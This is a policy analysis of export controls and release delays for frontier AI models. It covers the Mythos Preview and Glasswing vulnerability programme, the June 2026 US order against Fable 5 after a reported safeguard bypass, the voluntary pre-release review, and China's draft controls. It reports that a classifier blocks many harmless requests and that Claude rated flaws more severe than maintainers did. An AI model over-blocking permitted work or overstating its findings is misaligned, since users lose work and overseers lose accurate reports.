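A rival under a control may catch up more slowly than these rates suggest, because part of the measured progress comes from better training data. Some of that data is obtained by distillation, which a control on access can restrict. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

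The other reason is that some improvements help big developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If the pattern continues at larger scales, a rival short of chips gains less from the same published idea. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

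The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, the follower can match the leader's current model after twelve months. But if the leader has increased its compute fivefold in that time and the follower has added none, the leader's advantage in compute will have grown from 10 times to 50 times, even though the older capability has spread.

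A government that wanted a long delay would therefore have to slow research as well as restrict chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, works out what governments would need if they decided to halt the development of more advanced AI. The plan caps training compute, but better algorithms would eventually let somebody train a dangerous model below any cap. Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably require some limits on AI research. These would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, since inspectors would have to track what researchers were working on.

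### What the time is for

A government needs to decide how it will use a delay before it can judge whether the delay is long enough, since four months might be plenty for one purpose but useless for another.

Fixing software is one of the quicker ways to use a delay. Programmers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to the company's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and users then have to install the patch. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears. A four-month delay could cover this whole process for a flaw someone has already found, provided a programmer is free to work on it.

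Other defences take longer. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments prepare for AI that could help design a pathogen by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. That takes legislation and the cooperation of an industry spread over many countries. They also warn that a better model may be no defence in biology, because even a very capable one might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had designed. A short delay may achieve little against such a capability, and governments may need to stop it from spreading altogether.

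Governments could also use a delay to negotiate. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from spring 2026, urges the United States to seek an agreement with China before China matches Mythos. Either country would observe a "defensive catch-up period" whenever one of its new models clearly surpassed the state of the art. But the essay concedes that, if nuclear history is any guide, Beijing will not discuss controls credibly until it has comparable capabilities. In that case, delaying China's progress would also delay the talks.

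The last use is to keep a military lead. Chatham House describes American chip policy as an attempt to give the United States more time to advance its own AI. This use has no natural end, because the rival keeps improving. The lead also depends on how quickly the armed forces adopt new models. An army that takes two years to put a model into service gains little from getting it six months before its rival.

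### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave defenders some time on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. The company chose to do this, but a government order restricting access would have had much the same effect. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's announcement of a programme giving defenders access to the model, lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

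China Books Review reports that Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. The head start was shorter for some purposes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability the same month, and in July the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once.

Within seven weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

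Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

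The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public list of open-source flaws. Between 8 September and 2 November, total findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, but those marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has criticized the project from the start, but these figures come from Anthropic.

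About 4,900 flaws on the list were with maintainers and not yet marked as fixed. At 15 fixes every eight weeks, fixing them all would take almost fifty years. The list must be missing many repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches in September, twice as many as the list showed. Even the higher figure is less than two per cent of the findings at the time.

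Many of the findings may not deserve a fix. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3 per cent those ratings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as minor. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and that people had checked about 6,000 of them.

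So the head start helped some defenders much more than others. Mozilla pays engineers to fix its own browser and could act on the findings immediately. Volunteers received more reports than they could read. Anthropic's spending was also unbalanced, with up to 25 times as much for using the model as for the open-source groups that would have to deal with the results. Some partners may have used their credits to write patches, but people still had to check and install them.

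The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If Schneier is right, withholding Mythos achieved very little. Businesses did use Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. But Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos had an advantage, at least over the models on sale when it appeared. So do Britain's network tests, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks.

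### Why a few months might matter

Defenders get a more lasting benefit from a delay than attackers do, because patches keep working after it ends. If a company fixes a flaw in April, no model can use that flaw against an updated computer in August, whoever built it.

The supply of software is also concentrated, which helps defenders. A few companies make the operating systems and browsers on most of the world's devices, so repairs by a few dozen organisations can protect billions of people. These organisations can start with the worst flaws in the most widely used programs. Four months of work by Apple, Google and Microsoft might matter more for protecting people than the thousands of open findings in smaller projects.

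Defenders may be able to repeat this with each new model. As long as the leading developers stay ahead, they can give defenders a better model than most attackers have. Ball (2025) adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments that monitor frontier models learn early what many other people, including criminals, will soon be able to do. Ball expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year.

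Failing to impose a needed control is also harder to undo than imposing an unnecessary one, because a government can lift a control, but nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights. Barnett argues that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, and should take cheap precautions early, such as tracking AI chips and keeping chip production concentrated. This is a good argument for precautions that really are cheap, but a weaker one for cutting off paying customers, because a government could use it to justify restricting almost any new model.

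### Why a few months might not matter

James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models irrelevant. Lewis thinks at least four other countries can hack as well as the United States, or nearly as well, and China says it has two or three programmes that find flaws about as well as Mythos. A control cannot delay a capability that its target already has. Lewis also thinks the order damaged confidence in American suppliers and gave foreign customers a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models.

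This argument is persuasive for major intelligence services, but criminals cannot use a secret Chinese government programme, so a control could still delay them. China has also not published test results that would let outsiders check its claim.

Lewis sees insecure software as the underlying problem. Governments set safety standards for cars and aircraft but never did so for software, and Lewis would require companies to use AI to find and fix flaws in their software. Delay alone does not solve that problem. If volunteers are already fixing flaws as fast as they can, an extra month only lets them continue at the same slow pace for another month.

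The broader alternative to delay is resilience, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines as society's capacity to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for it partly because stopping a technology from spreading takes so much effort. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, governments could enforce the rules only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that downloadable models lack.

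Some defensive measures work no matter who has the model. A company can require a second proof of identity at login, close connections it doesn't need and keep good records of activity on its network. These steps make an attack harder even if the company hasn't installed the latest patch, and they remain useful if the estimate of the delay is wrong.

Building resilience can be slow, though. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* finds that organisations in fields where mistakes endanger people adopt new AI methods decades late, often for good reasons. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Criminals don't have to test their tools so carefully. A hospital may therefore remain exposed long after an attacker has a new model, and no realistic control would last long enough for the hospital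 to catch up.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* treats adaptation as a complement to restricting capabilities, and simple arithmetic supports this. A team that fixes ten flaws a month will fix 40 during a four-month delay. Doubling either the delay or the team would raise the total to 80. Doubling the team would also double the number of flaws fixed in each extra month of delay, so adaptation makes restriction more useful. A government that can afford only one should usually pay for the larger team, because it keeps working after the delay ends and hiring it does not upset foreign customers.

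### Evidence that would help decide

VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That count cannot settle the argument, because Lewis could cite it as proof that the danger was small, while Anthropic could reply that it reported the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the programme.

A better test would use the software as it stood in April 2026. Whenever a developer publishes a strong open-weight model, testers could use it to find flaws in those old versions, then check how many the software's owners had fixed by the model's release date. If the model found 100 serious flaws and the owners had already fixed 80, the delay would have given them a chance to fix most of them. If they had fixed only five, the delay would have achieved little. If the model found almost no flaws, the capability would not have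 spread yet, and the delay would not have ended.

Researchers could also compare organisations that received Mythos Preview in April with similar ones that had to wait. If the first group suffered fewer serious break-ins after comparable models became widely available, early access probably helped. The comparison would have to adjust for Anthropic's choice of many large companies with good security teams, which would probably have had fewer break-ins anyway.

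To compare delay with resilience directly, a government could pay for extra programmers at some overloaded open-source projects and measure how much faster those projects fixed serious flaws. If the backlog shrank quickly, a few months of warning before the next dangerous model would be much more useful than it was in 2026. If the backlog barely shrank, officials would need to find out what else was slowing repairs before they restricted another model to allow more time for them.

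## Choosing where to apply the control

Once officials know roughly how much time a control could gain, they must decide where to apply it. They can restrict the chips that developers need, the weights of finished models, customers' access to the running model, or the developer's freedom to release the model. The United States has tried all four since 2022, and it tried the last two within weeks of each other in June 2026.

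### Four places to act

| Where | American legal tool | What it can stop | What escapes it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licence for exports above a performance limit | Large training runs and mass use in the target country | Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips; models that need few chips | Chip sellers and foreign data centres |
| Weights | Licence to send the file abroad or show it to foreign staff | Rivals running or retraining a closed model themselves | Use of the model as an online service; weights already public | Developers with foreign researchers |
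| Access | Letter requiring a licence to serve foreigners (lawyers dispute its validity) | Use of a closed model, and distillation from it | Other models; answers that permitted users pass on | Customers who rely on the model |
| Release | Voluntary review before launch; a binding rule would probably need an act of Congress | All outside use, including downloads of an open-weight model | Foreign developers; domestic ones that decline | Developers and customers who have to wait |

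Chip controls work slowly, so an official who learns on a Friday that a model on general sale is dangerous cannot use them to address the danger by Monday.

A control on weights can take effect at once. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that whoever holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it to cause harm or study it to build a competitor. But a control on weights doesn't stop customers of a closed model from learning a great deal from its answers.

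A control on model weights affects the developer's own staff. Under the American deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) estimates that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most of the engineers. The share excluded must be lower than the foreign-born share, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule exempts. But the rule may still exclude the researchers a company needs to repair a dangerous model.

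A government can cut off access to a closed model within hours and restore it just as quickly. Most of the harm falls on customers who have built their work around the model and done nothing wrong.

A control at release avoids that disruption because nobody depends on the model yet. It can also cover an open-weight model before its weights are published, after which they cannot be recalled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with such models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. However, officials have to judge a model before the public has been able to find out what it can do.

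### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its central demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The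 order therefore covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The stated trigger was a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter itself gave no details of the security concern.

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut them down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. By midnight both models were offline worldwide, though Anthropic's older models kept running.

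The US government has for the first time used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that this creates uncertainty for cloud companies as well as AI developers, because both sell remote access to products that stay on their own machines.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had examined the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and that Lutnick now found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The control still applied to Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards.

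The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests it blocks.

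This extra safety inconveniences legitimate users, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, or about fifty harmless requests for each harmful one.

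Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
- It will quickly investigate significant weaknesses and patterns of misuse and tell the government about them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
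- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of these continue work that Anthropic was already doing, so it is unclear how far the lifting depended on them.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

American law lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports. Lawyers disagree about whether it counts as an export when a foreigner sends a question to a model in an American data centre and gets an answer.

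The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau, BIS, tell a single company that it now needs a licence. BIS does not have to consult the public first, as it often would for a general rule. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the order might control. The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are plainly technology, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, not its customers.

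Governments could also control particular answers. The export regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking software is controlled. An answer that helped somebody build such software could therefore count as technology.

The broadest reading covers any use of the running model. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, and Rozenshtein doubts that they do now. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. The vote shows that many legislators saw a gap, but a vote in one chamber is only modest evidence of what an older law means.

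*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, focuses on the deemed-export rule, which applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it does not reveal how the technology works. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or source code.

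The department would probably reply that access allows distillation, which may eventually give a rival much of what the weights contain. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can, with much work, get from object code back to source code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. The essay argues that there is no reason for the possibility of extraction to make a model's answers a controlled release when it does not do so for object code.

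The comparison is imperfect, because distillation is a common way to train models, while recovering source code is slow and inefficient. But distillation gives a rival a model that behaves like the original, without the original's weights or code. The critics' reading of the current deemed-export rule is therefore better, even if the government is right that access can be dangerous.

The letter also cited provisions that fitted its purpose badly. One concerns military-intelligence work by users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreigner. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence work the two models would make possible. Another provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to the department about the order's implications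 for the rest of the industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Other laws would not have solved the problem. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind them bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It made the informational-materials argument and relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise executive decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February, in a case where the same doctrine was central. But the department lifted its order a week after Legion sued, and the legal question remained open.

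### The arguments over the shutdown

The government had a serious reason to worry about Fable 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the order but accept that a hostile group could gain real advantages against fragile banks and infrastructure if the safeguards failed.

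In Rozenshtein's summary of the administration's account, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Anthropic considered the weakness minor. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new model releases.

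Sacks's account would justify acting quickly, since a model on general sale can do harm in days and a new regulation can take months. But it does not explain why the government did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said had the same level of ability as that shown in the reported results. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year made this selective treatment look worse, especially after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

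Security professionals objected that the order had taken a tool away from defenders. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, so a model that helps attackers find flaws also helps the people who protect a hospital or a bank. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and called the shutdown an "own goal" for national defence.

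The defenders' loss was probably modest. Anthropic's older models still worked, and many software maintainers already had more reported flaws than they could fix. But the order hurt attackers even less, because they could use any model with similar abilities and had no reason to obey American export law.

R Street also argues more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can record the serial number of a machine or chip, inspect the building where the buyer keeps it and return later to see whether it is still there. By contrast, the supplier of an online model has a user's email address, internet address and registration form. A user can disguise the internet address with cheap software, and an American user can send the model's answers to anyone.

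Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He compares American control of access to AI with China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, describing each as a critical chokepoint that a government can open or close as it likes.

The United States could turn the models off, as Froman says, and it did so faster than any customs service could have recovered a shipment of chips. But R Street is right that it could not turn them off only for selected people. If 100 million foreigners used a model and a nationality check caught 99 per cent of them, a million would still get in. That might be good enough for a control on ordinary commercial use, but not for one meant to stop a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one working account.

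A total shutdown avoids that problem but cuts off every customer. Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Businesses abroad also learned that a tool they depended on could become unavailable on a Friday evening. HSF Kramer advises companies to prepare contingency plans for losing American models, and notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to let it collect data on users' citizenship. If suppliers start to check citizenship routinely, a later order could be more selective, but the checks would somewhat reduce the privacy of everyone, including people no order ever covers.

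### Control at release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that dealt with the same danger much more gently. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

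A developer can ask officials whether its model is covered and, if so, give them access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Partners normally get a model before the public does, so officials could see it well over a month before general release.

The text says it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". R Street reports that the president had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued it would slow them relative to China.

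The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies potential gaps in a voluntary system. Leading developers may decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the danger. Storing sensitive details of many models on federal computers also gives spies an attractive target. Because the benchmark measures only hacking, a model that could help someone design a pathogen might never be reviewed.

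The government was still designing the voluntary system when the first important case arose. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it did so at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change of plan as "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

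A delay of that length costs a developer some sales but does not threaten its lead. A full 30 days would matter more, because the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones in December. A hold that long would use up a third of the time in which American developers can sell a better model than the ones available for free. They would lose less of that time if officials tested each model while its developer was still running its own safety tests.

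The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and tells the company when it may launch. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers have good reason to treat a request as an order. Critics on the right made the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 confirmed an earlier prediction that the executive order would become involuntary in practice.

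*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) also describes a de facto licensing system. The administration completed its framework of rules in August but did not publish it. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

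A licensing law normally gives an applicant a published standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. Developers of frontier models appear to have the burden of a licence without those protections. The Center for American Progress points out that no public rule would stop an administration from naming its own party a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other party.

On 30 September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, offers a more relaxed interpretation, reading the pledge as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The disagreement would be easier to settle if a leading developer launched a covered model against the government's wishes. If nothing happened to the company, that would show the system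 is voluntary, but no developer has an obvious reason to try it.

A compulsory review would face its own legal problems, especially for open-weight models. American courts are wary of rules that make people ask permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system for them include free-speech protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The government's legal power is therefore most doubtful before release, when it could still stop an open-weight model from spreading.

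### Errors the June order exposed

The Commerce Department's order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check. As a result, Americans whom the order allowed to keep using the models also lost access within hours. Asking Anthropic how it identified its customers would have revealed the problem beforehand. The letter of 26 June avoided it by listing approved organisations, which a supplier can identify, and allowing their foreign employees to use the models too.

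The order also covered Mythos 5, which the reported weakness hardly affected. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic had given it only to trusted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave those partners nothing new. The department in effect conceded this by letting Mythos 5 return first.

Officials do not appear to have tested for substitutes before they acted. Anthropic later gave the task behind the most serious result in the report to eight other models, and all eight could do it. They included Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which American officials could not have withdrawn by sending a letter. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and the finding does not rule out that the same weakness could have exposed something worse. But officials could have run the same comparison before sending the letter.

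The government had no remedy between doing nothing and cutting everyone off. Anthropic dealt with the weakness by training a new classifier, which took about two weeks. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes graduated responses. A narrow weakness would require a repair and closer monitoring, a more serious one would limit who could use the model, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. Under such a system, the department could have told Anthropic to make Fable 5 refuse all requests about hacking until the repair was ready, without cutting off the model's other users.

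Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the government restricted the model anyway three days after launch. Developers gain less from taking part in a review if it doesn't end in a decision that officials will stand by unless they learn something important. Rasser proposes that reviewers publish written findings, which would at least show what they knew at launch.

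Finally, no independent body checked the report before the government acted on it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). After the models had gone offline, the two sides were still disputing how serious the weakness was.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, was the natural body to settle that dispute. It had carried out more than 40 evaluations, and Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Rasser suggests giving an agency built around CAISI 72 hours to check an urgent claim. That might be enough if the agency had tested the model before release, but it would need more people than CAISI's staff of about 30. CAISI has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while the Institute for Progress,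 a Washington think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

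## Bringing other supplier governments into the control

The US government could withdraw Fable 5 in June, but only Beijing has authority over Chinese substitutes such as Moonshot AI's Kimi models. If one supplier government stays out of a control, customers can switch to companies in its country, which gives that government a reason to stay out.

### Two governments and one market

Suppose two countries each have one developer whose model can find and exploit software flaws. Each government decides whether its developer may sell to foreigners. Those sales are worth 10 points in total, and the two countries split them if both sell. Once either country sells, criminals get hold of a model and do 6 points of damage to each country. A second seller adds no damage, because the criminals need only one source.

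| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A 0, B 0 | A −6, B +4 |
| **A sells** | A +4, B −6 | A −1, B −1 |

A does better by selling, whether or not B sells. It gets 4 instead of 0 if B withholds, and loses 1 instead of 6 if B sells. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sell and end up worse off than if both had withheld.

The result depends on how the damage to each country, *h*, compares with the value of the whole market, *m*. If *h* is less than half of *m*, both countries gain from selling and have no reason to agree to withhold. If *h* is between half of *m* and *m*, they face the dilemma above. If *h* is more than *m*, even a country with the whole market to itself loses by selling, so each government would rather withhold as long as the other does too.

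Trust still matters in that last case. A government that expects its rival to sell will suffer the damage anyway and may as well take its share of the sales. If it thinks the rival will withhold with probability *p*, withholding is the better choice when

p > m / (2h − m)

With a market of 10 and damage of 12, a government gains from restricting sales only if it is more than 71 per cent sure that its rival will restrict them too. With damage of 24, 26 per cent is enough. Inspections can therefore help an agreement by raising *p*, and convincing evidence of danger can help by raising each government's estimate of *h*.

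The example treats both countries as equally exposed, which fits criminal hacking fairly well but not a control that one country aims at the other. Washington could persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict chipmaking machines, but it cannot expect Beijing to help keep advanced AI from the Chinese army. Washington and Beijing have more reason to cooperate on keeping dangerous models from criminals, whom neither controls.

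### China's draft controls

Beijing began considering controls on its own models around the time of the American order. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that closed-door talks with companies began in June 2026. The options ranged from simply registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting foreign downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Overseas customers could still have used the models online. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that officials discussed treating leaks of model technology as a national security offence and restricting the funding of start-ups.

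China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published their proposal on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

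- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The proposal would also require a licence for models of any size trained on "important data", and would ban the export of those trained on "core data". Both are Chinese legal categories for information related to national security, and core data is the more sensitive.

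Other entries cover what a model can do and the equipment behind it. Companies could not export technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and would need a licence to export AI that helps find software flaws. They would also need one for software that coordinates 60 or more AI agents, subject to conditions on speed and consistency. They could not export an agent built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure if it performed well enough. According to 荣, a company selling a complete computing centre with 10,000 AI chips to the Middle East or South-East Asia would also need a licence.

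The exemptions are broad. Foreigners may still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that installing such a model on servers abroad counts as an export, but the developer can get an automatic licence if the servers belong to its own cloud. Developers who want to publish a model's weights also qualify for an automatic licence, and the catalogue doesn't cover technology that is already public.

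One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The rule also applies to deals that were already under way.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported this in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) and said that both companies went on to publish models and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates the passage as saying that they "obtained" the rights to do so, which suggests official approval, but the Chinese is closer to saying that they completed the paperwork and then went ahead.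 Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters.

The ministries took comments until 15 November and appear not to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Companies must keep registering until the ministries issue one.

### How the thresholds apply to Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the limit of 2 trillion. But anyone may still download and copy its weights, because Moonshot published them in July and public technology is exempt. Under the new rules, Moonshot would need a licence to install a privately improved version on a Malaysian bank's servers. It would also need one to publish a successor of the same size, but it could expect to get it automatically.

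荣 applies the limits to other Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, but the versions Alibaba has already published are exempt for the same reason as Kimi K3. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit too, and the exemption doesn't cover it because it is a closed model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten, which would make it a restricted model if DeepSeek had not published it.

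The top-ten condition could be hard to apply. No Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis' ranking in early December, so none would have met the condition by that ranking. The restriction could also stop applying to a Chinese model from one week to the next because an American competitor had released a better one.

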